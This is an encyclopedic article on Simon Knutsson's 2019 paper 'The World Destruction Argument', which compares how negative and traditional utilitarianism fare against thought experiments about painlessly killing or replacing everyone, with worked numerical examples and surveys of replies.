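# Simon Knutsson's paper "The World Destruction Argument"

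## The objection to negative utilitarianism before the paper, 1955 to 2016

A well-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make it right to kill everyone or destroy the world. In *The world destruction argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) argues that this gives no one a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, because that view faces an objection at least as strong, namely that it would make it right to kill everyone and replace them with better-off beings.

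### The theories

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which whether an act is right depends only on the resulting well-being. Well-being is how good or bad a life or an experience is for the one who has it. It can be positive, as in enjoyment, or negative, as in pain. Here, "suffering" means negative well-being. Utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, the broader view that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. A consequentialist may also count results other than well-being, such as beauty or knowledge.

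Knutsson states the two theories as criteria of rightness, which say what makes an act right and leave open how people should go about deciding. On negative total act-utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if the resulting sum of negative well-being is at least as small as the sum from any other available act. On traditional total act-utilitarianism, also called classical utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if the resulting sum of well-being, positive minus negative, is at least as great as the sum from any other available act. Write P(a) for all the positive well-being that results from an act a, and N(a) for all the negative well-being. Then a is right

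- on negative utilitarianism, if and only if N(a) ≤ N(b) for every available act b;
- on traditional utilitarianism, if and only if P(a) − N(a) ≥ P(b) − N(b) for every available act b.

Suppose that one act leads to 100 units of positive and 10 units of negative well-being, and another leads to 20 and 5. If these are the only options, the first act is right according to traditional utilitarianism because it has the higher net well-being (90 against 15), while the second is right according to negative utilitarianism because it has less negative well-being (5 against 10). A third option, painlessly ending all life, would lead to zero units of both, which makes it the best of the three according to negative utilitarianism and the worst according to traditional utilitarianism.

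Strong negative utilitarianism gives positive well-being no weight. Weak forms count both well-being and suffering but give suffering more weight. Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) use this division in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*. They count lexical views among the weak forms. On these views, a higher-ranked value always takes priority over a lower one, however much of the lower there is. Negative utilitarianism also includes the view that some suffering is so bad that no amount of good can outweigh it. Prioritarianism resembles weak negative utilitarianism, but it gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, whether the benefit is relief from pain or added happiness.

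### Popper, Hedenius and Smart

The English-language debate began with Karl Popper's remark in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that there is, ethically, "no symmetry between suffering and happiness." He thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He proposed the least avoidable suffering for all in place of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), points out that Popper was drafting principles for public policy and listed this one with two others, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

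In Sweden, Ingemar Hedenius came upon the objection in 1955 while working out his own theory. Hedenius was a consequentialist who counted friendship, love, freedom and beauty among the good things, along with pleasure. Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, reconstructs the argument from an essay in Hedenius's book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). Hedenius asked there whether life as a whole is good. Nobody knows enough about the past and the future to do the sum, he wrote, but he came to think that nobody needs to. Some evils are so heavy that no number of goods can outweigh them, and his examples include war, extreme poverty and the torture of a child to death. Such evils exist, so human life taken as a whole is bad. If people can abolish a bad thing without making the rest of the world worse, they have a duty to do so, and apart from human beings and their experiences Hedenius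 took the universe to have no value either way. Hence anyone who could kill humanity very quickly ought to do it. (The speed matters because a slow end might cause more suffering than it prevented.)

Hedenius could hardly imagine anything more unreasonable than a duty to blow up himself, his family and the rest of mankind. But he would not give up his pessimism, and he refused to call human life sacred because he thought murdering Hitler would have been good. In 1955 he instead gave up impartiality between times. He decided that people should give past good and evil much less weight than present good and evil, so people in each age judge life from their own time and have no right to make their verdict final. By 1982, in an exchange with the philosopher Lars Bergström, he conceded outright that a view he sympathised with had an absurd consequence. This time he responded that the rule "remove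 whatever is more bad than good" does not apply to life as a whole.

Hedenius's earlier repair is weaker than it looks. Discounting past evils still leaves present and future evils to be counted, so the repair depends almost entirely on respect for what later people may think. His later repair is openly ad hoc, and he defended it on the ground that abstract principles have to give way to what people can accept morally. He did not conclude in either case that he should move to traditional utilitarianism. He was not a negative utilitarian either. He needed only the premises that some evil outweighs any good and that such evil occurs, so the objection threatens many lexical views as well as the strong theory.

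In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short note in the journal *Mind*, R. N. Smart of the University of London gave the objection its English form and negative utilitarianism its name. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die in the ordinary course of events. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart assumes we would all call this wicked. The example does not depend on future generations, because preventing the suffering of people now alive is enough to create the duty.

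Smart applied the same reasoning to smaller cases, such as a painless murder, which it implies would benefit the victim. Relatives may grieve, but a negative utilitarian could call their grief irrational. A society without a rule against murder may fall into chaos, but the state could license such killings. Smart wrote that positive utilitarianism "does better" in all these matters, since it can point to the enjoyment that the victims would have had. "The World Destruction Argument" (2019) disputes this comparison but not the case of the ruler itself.

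Smart admitted that his example of the "benevolent world-exploder" did not quite work against Popper, who could call the exploder intolerant or tyrannical. He replied that the principle against tyranny rests on the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and that there is no long run if the world is destroyed. According to Ord, Popper answered that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were a criterion of right action, but that he had never meant it as one. Anyone who holds the theory in the form that Knutsson defines cannot give that answer.

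### A standard objection

Later philosophers mostly repeated the argument. Knutsson lists its endorsers as J. J. C. Smart (R. N. Smart's brother) in 1973, Rem B. Edwards in 1986, Mario Bunge in 1989, David Heyd in 1992, Arrhenius and Bykvist in 1995, Ord in 2013 and Torbjörn Tännsjö in 2015. He notes that Heyd wrote of humanity ending itself painlessly through collective suicide or by having no more children, and did not mention killing others. Knutsson also says that Tännsjö only appears to endorse the argument, because Tännsjö brings it up and shortly afterwards concludes that suffering should not have lexical weight. Knutsson finds the objection in applied writing too, including an overview of psychiatric ethics and an article on the dangers of bioengineering.

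Arrhenius and Bykvist, who call it the most famous argument against Popper's view, examine it more closely than most. They consider a reply open to those who think that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Most people prefer to go on living, so killing everyone would frustrate a great many preferences, which a negative utilitarian of this kind would have to count as bad. Arrhenius and Bykvist give two answers. One could say that a frustrated preference needs somebody to have it, and after the killing there is nobody. And even if the frustration does count, it would probably be outweighed by all the small frustrations of every future person. Seventeen years later, Roger Chao relied on the same reply in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (2012), complaining that philosophers used world destruction as "the knockdown argument" and had therefore done very little work on other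 versions of the theory. Chao does weigh the harm of killing against the harm of continued existence, but he assumes that the wish to live will usually outweigh the latter, which Arrhenius and Bykvist had disputed for the total version.

They also rejected traditional utilitarianism, because it allows small gains for many well-off people to make up for ruinous losses to a few, and they proposed a weak negative utilitarianism of their own. So not everyone who endorsed the objection was a traditional utilitarian. Knutsson claims only that those who use the argument often sympathise with some other form of consequentialism, usually traditional utilitarianism.

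Ord fits that description. He wrote his essay for friends in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and told them that mainstream philosophers treat negative utilitarianism as a non-starter. He called himself "very sympathetic towards Utilitarianism, carefully construed". Retelling R. N. Smart's argument, he wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "(even by violent means)", because this would involve little suffering compared with everyday life. In Smart's original example the ruler's weapon is painless, but Smart added that somewhat painful methods might also be justifiable, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually outweigh the brief misery of a stiletto in his back.

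The parenthesis matters to Knutsson, who thinks that phrases of this sort make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. He separates the complaint about violence from a more general one, that the theory gives suffering too much weight. Someone could make the general complaint without mentioning killing, for instance by asking whether it would be right to give up a vast amount of happiness peacefully to spare one person a trivial pain. Ord makes the general complaint too. He regards as his main argument a case in which everyone would accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. Negative utilitarians, he says, would have to stop them, even though the exchange makes them all better off. Comparing what rival theories imply about mass killing does not answer that argument.

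Ord also suspected that many people drawn to negative utilitarianism really want to help the worst off. As a test, he proposed a choice between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering and giving a little happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers the second, or hesitates, has a reason to consider prioritarianism, which Ord thought flawed but much more plausible than negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* describes his essay as apparently quite influential and often cited.

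### The replacement argument

Traditional utilitarians had faced a similar objection for decades. In *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, Dale Jamieson (1984) reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of two arguments. One was the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. He called the other the Replacement Argument. In the passage Knutsson quotes, Jamieson writes that it purports to show that a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive", provided that they are replaced with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived.

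The result follows from the traditional criterion, on which an act is right if it results in at least as much total well-being as any alternative. If everyone is killed and replaced by equally happy people, and nothing else changes, the total is the same as if everyone had been left alone, so both acts are permissible. If the replacements are slightly happier, leaving everyone alone is wrong. R. N. Smart's defence of positive utilitarianism does not avoid this result, because the replacements' enjoyment makes up for the enjoyment the victims lose.

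According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned the replacement argument against utilitarianism since 1984, while they have kept citing the argument against negative utilitarianism. He gives no count of publications, and the claim holds only for the replacement of everyone. Philosophers have discussed small-scale replacement a good deal, asking whether a utilitarian may kill a farm animal or an infant if another with as good a life takes its place. Knutsson himself lists such cases among the well-known counterexamples to utilitarianism. Still, his list of people who endorsed the objection to negative utilitarianism shows how regularly it came up.

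### From a reply to Ord to a journal article

Knutsson first made the comparison in a June 2016 reply to Ord. Knutsson (2016) found it peculiar that Ord endorsed the world destruction argument when others had made similar arguments against the theory Ord favoured, and he quoted Jamieson's passage as an example. He wrote that Ord should have either left the argument out or explained why his own form of utilitarianism is less open to it. He added that utilitarians have several replies to the charge that their theory permits terrible acts, and that negative utilitarians can use the same replies. Knutsson revised the text until 2018, and it now refers readers to the draft of the later paper.

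In the reply, Knutsson also disputes Ord's statement that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. He names several who had supported it or something close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Arrhenius and Bykvist, who had placed themselves in the negative utilitarian family. Some of them supported weak or qualified versions, and Knutsson allows that Ord may have meant that the strong theory lacked support.

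Knutsson began the paper while working at the Foundational Research Institute, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, especially in the far future. By the time it was published, he was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, supervised by Arrhenius and Bykvist, both of whom he lists as endorsers of the argument. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Bykvist and Tännsjö for comments and Jamieson for correspondence.

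Knutsson posted a draft of the paper on his website on 12 September 2017. The journal *Inquiry* received the paper on 16 January 2019 and accepted it on 18 July. During revision, Knutsson cut a section on whether people's intuitions about mass killing are reliable, but kept it as an appendix to the version on his website. *Inquiry* published the article online on 29 August 2019 and included it in a 2021 issue (volume 64, number 10, pages 1004–1023).

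## The 2019 paper: five cases of killing everyone, and how to compare theories

In the published paper, Knutsson extends the comparison he made in his reply to Ord. He collects five cases from earlier writers, rewords them, and renames all but one. In each case, someone can kill everyone, and a theory implies that doing so would be right. He calls arguments of this kind elimination arguments, a term he takes from Arrhenius and Bykvist.

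### The five cases

Two of the cases target negative utilitarianism:

- Elimination: Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- Paradise with Suffering: The world has become a paradise, but it would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, if it went on. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly.

The other three target traditional utilitarianism:

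- Traditional Utilitarian Elimination: If humans or sentient life continue to exist, the future will hold more negative than positive well-being. Someone can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth.
- Suboptimal Earth: Someone can kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with new ones, such as genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future sum of well-being would then be greater, perhaps only slightly.
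- Suboptimal Paradise: The world has become a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total, again perhaps only slightly more.

Elimination is the case that Hedenius and R. N. Smart described, and Suboptimal Earth is a version of Jamieson's replacement argument with better-off replacements. Paradise with Suffering comes from David Pearce, a writer who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), Pearce asks whether it would be better if life had never arisen, even if a pinprick were the only unpleasant experience it contained. A negative utilitarian might answer that a pinprick is not suffering. Pearce finds this ad hoc because it requires a cut-off point that nobody can justify. He expects almost everyone to treat a willingness to sacrifice the world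 over a pinprick as a refutation of the strict theory. Knutsson turns Pearce's question about life never arising into a case of killing.

The cases require different background conditions. Elimination requires only that there will be suffering in the future and that the killing would prevent it. Suboptimal Earth requires someone who can produce the replacements. All five assume that the agent has no better option. For example, if someone could peacefully abolish all suffering, a negative utilitarian would have at least as much reason to do that as to kill everyone.

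Although the paper's title refers to world destruction, Knutsson writes about killing because it is simpler and more realistic. The difference hardly affects his comparison. On both theories, only well-being has final value, meaning value for its own sake, so destroying mountains and paintings along with the people makes things worse only if it affects someone's well-being. He also considers only individual agents, because the comparison might be quite different for a state or a world government.

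His focus on killing also separates the objection from the general complaint about the weight given to suffering, which Ord illustrates with an example in which nobody dies. A utopia full of love and joy, without suffering, is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants with only the mild pleasures of listening to muzak and eating potatoes. One person can decide whether this happens. There is no suffering either way, so a strict negative utilitarian is indifferent, which Ord calls "devastatingly callous". Traditional utilitarianism does not have this implication, and the five cases do not weaken Ord's example.

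The two complaints are harder to separate in Paradise with Suffering. Much of the case's force comes from how trivial the suffering is, and Pearce's original question is troubling even without any killing. Knutsson accepts that the complaints are connected, because how people weigh happiness against suffering may affect how objectionable they find the killing.

### Could a classical utilitarian destroy the world?

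J. J. C. Smart, who had endorsed the objection to negative utilitarianism, thought his own theory was nearly safe from it. In a 1989 chapter titled *Negative Utilitarianism*, like his brother's note, he wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world-exploder only by being a pessimist "like Schopenhauer". Such a person would have to believe that sentient beings are inevitably, or at least for the most part, more miserable than happy. Knutsson corrects him in a footnote, pointing out that traditional utilitarianism can imply that killing everyone would be right even if the beings now alive are more happy than miserable. This does not require anything close to Schopenhauer's pessimism.

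The footnote does not explain why, but the reasons follow from the criterion. Traditional utilitarianism adds up amounts of well-being, regardless of how many people have positive or negative well-being. Suppose that 99 people will each have 1 unit of positive well-being and one person will have 100 units of negative well-being. The sum is −1, so painlessly killing all hundred would be better than letting them live, even though nearly all of them would be happy. The total could also be negative when the present generation is happy, if later generations are miserable enough. The BLTC Research essay gives the extreme case, in which the world's pleasures and pains balance exactly and one more pinprick makes the classical sum negative, so that destruction would be better.

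Under classical utilitarianism, killing everyone and replacing them could be right even if total well-being would otherwise be positive. Everyone now alive could be very happy, as long as their replacements had more well-being in total. Smart's remark is more defensible if a world-exploder leaves nothing behind, because a classical utilitarian would then have to expect future well-being to be negative in total, though that is still a much weaker belief than Schopenhauer's.

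### A worked comparison

The following figures are invented. An agent has three options, any killing is painless, and the numbers stand for all future well-being.

| Option | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 300 | 90 | 210 |

Neither negative nor traditional utilitarianism allows the agent to let people live. On negative utilitarianism, the agent should kill everyone without replacing them, because this leads to the least suffering, whereas on traditional utilitarianism the agent should also replace them, because this leads to the greatest net sum.

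If replacement is impossible, only negative utilitarianism requires the killing, since traditional utilitarianism ranks carrying on (60) above an empty world (0). If the only options are carrying on and replacement, only traditional utilitarianism requires the killing (210 for replacement against 60 for carrying on). Negative utilitarianism forbids it because replacement would raise suffering from 40 to 90. Knutsson describes a scenario of this sort, in which many more beings take our place and have more positive and more negative well-being in total. So the situations in which traditional utilitarianism requires killing everyone are not a subset of those in which negative utilitarianism does.

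The choice between carrying on and replacement is somewhat artificial, because someone who can kill everyone and then create replacements can usually stop after the killing. The choice is more natural if the new beings kill the old ones.

In Suboptimal Paradise, suppose that the paradise will contain 100 units of positive well-being if it continues and 110 if someone kills and replaces its inhabitants, with no suffering either way. Traditional utilitarianism requires killing and replacing them. Negative utilitarianism permits either option, because neither involves any suffering. When Knutsson writes that killing everyone "would be right" according to a theory, he means that the theory requires it or merely permits it.

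Negative utilitarianism does not require the killing here, which counts slightly in its favour. But the strict theory still permits killing everyone in this paradise without replacing them, for no reason at all. Other negative views lack even this advantage. Ord expects nearly everyone who hears his muzak example to move at least to a lexical view on which happiness can break ties. On that view, happiness breaks the tie in Suboptimal Paradise in favour of killing and replacing everyone.

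### Prioritarianism and a pluralist theory

Knutsson compares only the two forms of utilitarianism in detail, but he thinks that his argument "generalises well to prioritarianism". He does not work out a case. To do so one needs an exact version of the view, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). If w₁, …, w_N are the lifetime well-being levels of the N people in an outcome, the value of the outcome is

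g(w₁) + … + g(w_N),

where g is a function that always rises as well-being rises, but more and more slowly. This is what gives the worse off their extra weight. The encyclopedia uses the square root as an example of g. The formula only ranks outcomes, and it becomes a theory of right action when combined with consequentialism.

Suppose that ten people will each have a lifetime well-being of 9 if they live on and 4 if someone kills them now. Each replacement would also have 9. If we count the square root of each person's well-being, a full life counts for 3 and a shortened life for 2.

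- Sparing everyone gives 10 × 3 = 30.
- Killing everyone and creating four replacements gives 10 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 32.

Four replacements are therefore enough to justify the killing, while three would give only 29. Traditional utilitarianism uses the unweighted sums. Sparing everyone gives 90, while killing them gives 85 with five replacements and 94 with six, so six are needed to justify the killing. In this example, prioritarianism requires fewer replacements, even though four replacements lower total well-being from 90 to 76. This is because each victim loses the units between 4 and 9, which have relatively little weight, while each replacement gets all the units from 0 upwards, including those with the most weight.

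This calculation assumes that prioritarians should add up weighted well-being even when the options contain different people. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, points out that this is an extra assumption, and that one could take the average instead. In the example, the average weighted value falls from 3 to about 2.3 with four replacements, so killing would be wrong. But averaging does not remove the problem, because with ten replacements at a well-being of 25 each, the average would be 3.5 and killing everyone would be right again.

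Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made prioritarianism prominent, thought that it does not apply at all when different people would exist in different outcomes. A prioritarian who agrees with him avoids the calculation, but needs some other principle to say what is wrong with the killing in Suboptimal Earth. Francis argues that even this restricted prioritarianism has consequences for populations of different sizes. Take three possible populations:

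- A contains one person at 100.
- B contains the same person at 100 and a second person barely above 0.
- C contains both people at about 50, with a total slightly below 100.

Prioritarians have to rank C above B, because C gives much more to the worse-off person while lowering total well-being only slightly. If adding a life worth living never makes things worse, B is not worse than A. But if A were at least as good as C, it would be better than B, since C is better than B. Prioritarians who accept these premises therefore cannot hold that A is at least as good as C, even though A has more total well-being and its one inhabitant is much better off. Francis's argument involves no killing, but it makes it harder for prioritarians to dismiss the result with four replacements, in which more people also share a smaller total.

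Prioritarianism is also more vulnerable than traditional utilitarianism to cases without replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when prioritarians apply their formula to new people, adding someone at a negative level of well-being makes an outcome worse by more than adding someone at the matching positive level makes it better. If the future will contain equal numbers of each, the traditional sum is zero but the prioritarian sum is negative. A prioritarian would then have a reason to prevent that future, leaving aside what people now alive would lose. All this supports Knutsson's expectation, at least for versions of prioritarianism that use such sums to rank populations of different sizes.

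He also suggests that the argument applies to some theories that are not purely consequentialist. His example is a pluralist theory on which people ought to maximise final value, which includes both well-being and beauty, but should also have the virtue of courage even when it does not lead to better results. Someone could object that this theory implies that a person should eliminate the world and replace it with a more beautiful one containing more positive well-being, if doing so is consistent with a courageous character.

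The example works because courage does not rule out mass killing. A pluralist theory that included justice, or a right not to be killed, could forbid the act regardless of its consequences. Knutsson claims only that the argument covers "some" pluralist theories, and he describes them as peripheral to the paper.

### How to compare theories

The paper does not lay out its reasoning as a list of premises, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

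1. An objection gives a reason to prefer theory B to theory A only if B escapes objections of that kind or answers them better than A does.
2. Traditional utilitarianism does not escape elimination arguments, because it implies that killing everyone would be right in Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise.
3. Traditional utilitarianism does not answer elimination arguments better than negative utilitarianism does.
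4. Therefore, elimination arguments give no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

Premise 2 follows from the traditional criterion of rightness, so premise 3 is the best one for a critic to challenge. A critic could accept that both theories have terrible implications and still hold that one theory's implications are worse or arise in more realistic situations.

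Premise 1 affects what counts as a useful defence. In the appendix he cut from the journal version, Knutsson considers Tännsjö's view that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Tännsjö thinks the intuition against this is unreliable, partly because it comes from an evolved reluctance to kill with physical force. If he is right, this helps negative utilitarians just as much. A traditional utilitarian would need to show that intuitions against killing to reduce suffering are more reliable than intuitions against killing to increase net well-being, and Knutsson knew of no argument for that.

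The closest argument he could find was that people cannot grasp how many replacements there would be or how happy. He replies that people cannot grasp the scale of future suffering either, and that one could rewrite the cases with fewer beings and ordinary human levels of well-being.

The argument does not show that negative or traditional utilitarianism is true. It also does not show that the objection fails against either theory, since someone may reject both because they think no acceptable theory could make it right to kill everyone. *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, makes the related point that many objections to utilitarianism also challenge other forms of consequentialism.

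There is a similar dispute about other problems in ethics. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that certain puzzles in decision theory and population ethics are puzzles for everyone. *Puzzles for Some*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they are problems only for people drawn to very formal theories, whose assumptions others can reject. Someone who believes that killing innocent people is wrong regardless of the results could say the same about Knutsson's five cases. But Knutsson is writing for people who are already attracted to such theories and are deciding between them.

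Knutsson states his conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger, in the abstract, is that the arguments against rival consequentialist theories are "at least as persuasive" as the world destruction argument is against negative utilitarianism. To establish this, he must compare the cases and the replies to them and show that the rival theories do no better. The weaker is that critics who prefer those theories must either use another argument or explain in more detail why their own theory is less vulnerable. Knutsson (2016) had asked the same of Ord.

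The five cases largely establish the weaker conclusion. A critic who cites Elimination without addressing Suboptimal Earth has not finished the comparison. The stronger conclusion does not follow, because a critic who has not yet given an explanation may still have a good one. In his closing section, Knutsson writes that he has "not found" any reply that is more convincing in defence of traditional utilitarianism, and that the arguments give no reason to prefer it "as things stand". This wording fits the weaker conclusion better than the abstract's wording does.

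### Comparing other objections

Knutsson suggests that philosophers could examine other objections to negative utilitarianism in the same way. His example is the objection that negative utilitarianism implies no obligation to raise many individuals' positive well-being, to prevent a decrease in it, or to create many new beings who would have it, even if doing so would cost little or nothing. He thinks that a negative utilitarian has several good replies:

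- There is no such thing as positive well-being. This is Knutsson's own view.
- In real life, raising positive well-being is never free, because the agent could have tried to prevent severe suffering instead.
- If positive well-being exists, people who have more of it tend to suffer less, so a negative utilitarian would generally have reason to increase it when this costs almost nothing.
- Many other people care about positive well-being, and cooperating with them is a good way to reduce suffering.

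The last three replies depend on facts about the real world. Knutsson justifies this by saying that critics who want to set aside unrealistic counterexamples to their own morality should use realistic ones against negative utilitarianism. But he does not name a matching objection to traditional utilitarianism, which implies that people should increase well-being when doing so has no downside. By the standard in premise 1, this objection does not apply to traditional utilitarianism, so negative utilitarians have to answer it directly.

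## The 2019 paper: does traditional utilitarianism have better replies?

Philosophers have long raised smaller counterexamples to utilitarianism, such as a doctor who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others, or a sheriff who frames and executes an innocent person to prevent riots. Knutsson takes three replies utilitarians have given to such examples and applies them to killing everyone. Utilitarians can say that the killing would be less objectionable than it seems, that it would never be the best act in real life, or that people should follow good rules and habits instead of calculating. For each reply, he asks whether it helps traditional utilitarianism more than negative utilitarianism.

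### Which theory permits more killing?

A traditional utilitarian might say that their theory at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that "fewer" is too unclear until someone explains how to count possible situations.

If the only options are to let the world carry on or to kill everyone painlessly, negative utilitarianism always permits the killing, while traditional utilitarianism permits it only if future suffering would be at least as great as future positive well-being. The critic therefore has an advantage in R. N. Smart's original case, where the ruler has just these two options, but this advantage does not extend to cases where the ruler could also kill everyone and replace them.

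### How well life on Earth goes

A negative utilitarian can also say that killing everyone would destroy little of value, because sentient beings on Earth, taken together, fare terribly. Knutsson finds this very plausible. For humans, he cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that human life is much worse than most people think and that biases make people's assessments of their own lives unreliable. For farm animals, he cites F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, an animal welfare expert, who each rated the lives of US farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

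| Animal | Shields | Norwood |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | −8 | 3 |
| Caged laying hens | −7 | −8 |
| Fish | −7 | no score cited |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Dairy cows | 0 | 4 |
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |

Knutsson points out that chickens, hens and fish are the most numerous of these animals and that most of their scores are around −7 or −8. But the two experts disagree about whether chickens raised for meat have good or bad lives overall, and their scores for them are 11 points apart. Norwood also gives cage-free hens a 2.

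Norwood explained his scores in an email exchange that Knutsson (2013) published. He called them "little more than judgment calls". He said slaughter had probably had little effect on them, because it is brief compared with the rest of an animal's life, and that he had tried to include unusually bad cases in an average, but his whole numbers might describe the median animal instead. Both points suggest the scores are too high, as Knutsson believes. But Norwood also said the killing of male chicks would count against eggs even if the chicks felt no pain, so his scores for eggs may reflect both well-being and moral disapproval.

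The evidence on wild animals has changed since Knutsson wrote. He relied partly on a 1995 paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who used an evolutionary model to conclude that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the model. The corrected model does not show whether there is more suffering or enjoyment.

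In the corrected model, animals that reproduce enjoy it and animals that fail to reproduce suffer. Both feelings use biological resources, and natural selection maximizes the contrast between them for a given average use of resources per animal. If most animals fail, intense suffering would use a lot of resources across the population, so selection makes it milder. Suppose that nine animals fail for every one that succeeds. If the average use is 1 unit per animal, the formula that Groff and Ng use as an illustration gives the successful animal about 2.3 units of enjoyment and the other nine a total of about 0.9 units of suffering. If the average is 3 units, enjoyment is about 3.0 and total suffering is about 7.2, so suffering predominates.

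In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Freitas-Groff (2019) stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models reveal little either way. Hunger, for example, must stay unpleasant however common it is, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Knutsson also mentions starvation, violence, disease and injury among wild animals, and the correction does not affect that evidence.

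Some philosophers reject the gloomy view about humans. Tännsjö (2021), in *Who Cares?*, argues that evolution probably gave most people moderately happy lives, since happiness makes them want to go on living. He admits that his argument fails if unhappiness counts for much more than happiness. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, considers the value of the planet's continued existence an open question, given how much suffering there is.

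Even if Knutsson is right about life on Earth, this does little to distinguish the theories. If total future well-being would be negative, traditional utilitarianism also implies that painlessly ending life would be better than letting it continue. A traditional utilitarian who wants to replace everyone can also say that not much would be lost. And facts about present suffering are irrelevant to the two cases set in a paradise.

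### Visions of the future

Someone might find the killing easier to accept if they knew what would follow. In a 2016 newspaper article that Knutsson translates from Swedish, Tännsjö imagined wiser, more peaceful and happier beings replacing humans, first genetically improved ones and later artificial intelligences. He pictured a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot." Knutsson notes that Tännsjö wrote about replacing humans, perhaps peacefully and gradually, and did not recommend killing them. In his 2021 paper, Tännsjö still finds it acceptable for the last human to give way to a happier species, although he thinks extinction without a better replacement would be sad.

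A negative utilitarian can describe a much darker future. Knutsson mentions the historian Edward Peters's claim that late twentieth-century torture could produce far more intense pain than earlier methods, and expects future torture to be much worse. He asks why humanity should not step down to spare its future victims. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen raises the further concern that people who treat animals so badly may also mistreat digital minds if they see them mainly as tools.

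Neither vision does much to answer the objection. People can hope for happier successors, or want to prevent future torture, and still think it wrong to kill everyone for that purpose. Tännsjö's vision is attractive partly because readers can imagine the old generation leaving peacefully.

### Killing to prevent harm

Knutsson suggests that a negative utilitarian's strongest reply may be that killing everyone would be regrettable but the lesser evil. Traditional utilitarians cannot say this in the same sense if the beings who replace those killed would have more suffering as well as more happiness, because the killing would then add to the bad things in the world. They can say only that forgoing the extra happiness would be worse. Knutsson responds that killing to prevent something bad is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are euthanising an injured animal, a police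 officer shooting someone who is about to kill, and killing in war to prevent more violence. He does not think creating happier beings can justify such a serious act.

Judgements about lesser injuries support this distinction. Pomona College's *Wrongful life lawsuits*, a set of course notes drawing on an article by Seana Shiffrin, contrasts two people who each break someone's arm. One does it while pulling the victim out of a burning car, and the other does it so that the victim can enjoy time off and an insurance payment. The rescuer is much easier to excuse. But both act to benefit the person they injure, whereas someone who kills and replaces everyone benefits only the replacements.

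Knutsson's examples all involve grave harm, whereas the killing in Paradise with Suffering might prevent only mild, brief pain. Nobody thinks that a police officer may shoot one person to spare another a headache. The standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) also differs in who is killed. There, the person killed is culpably trying to murder someone, but most of the people who would die in Elimination threaten no one. They are more like the innocent bystander in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, whose death is justifiable as a lesser evil only if it is substantially less bad than the harm it prevents. Elimination might pass that test if the future will contain enough suffering, but Paradise with Suffering clearly does not.

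The lesser-evil reply favours negative utilitarianism only in some comparisons. Killing to prevent terrible suffering seems less objectionable than killing the inhabitants of a perfect world so that slightly happier beings can replace them. But suppose the replacements in Suboptimal Earth would be far happier than humans and suffer much less. A traditional utilitarian could then also call the killing the lesser evil, and would have a better excuse than a negative utilitarian who destroys a paradise to prevent a headache.

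### The denial of positive well-being

Knutsson has a more radical reason for giving no weight to positive well-being. He thinks there is none and never will be, though negative utilitarians do not have to agree. He thinks nothing is good for anyone in itself. When people say that recovering from an illness was good for someone, he would take them to mean that the person would otherwise have been worse off. He also thinks that some experiences feel bad but none feels better than neutral. He accepts that people can be tranquil and free from pain, which Epicurus counted as a kind of pleasure. He might call an experience at a spa pleasant, but only in comparison with the discomfort he often feels. His main feeling after major accomplishments has been relief.

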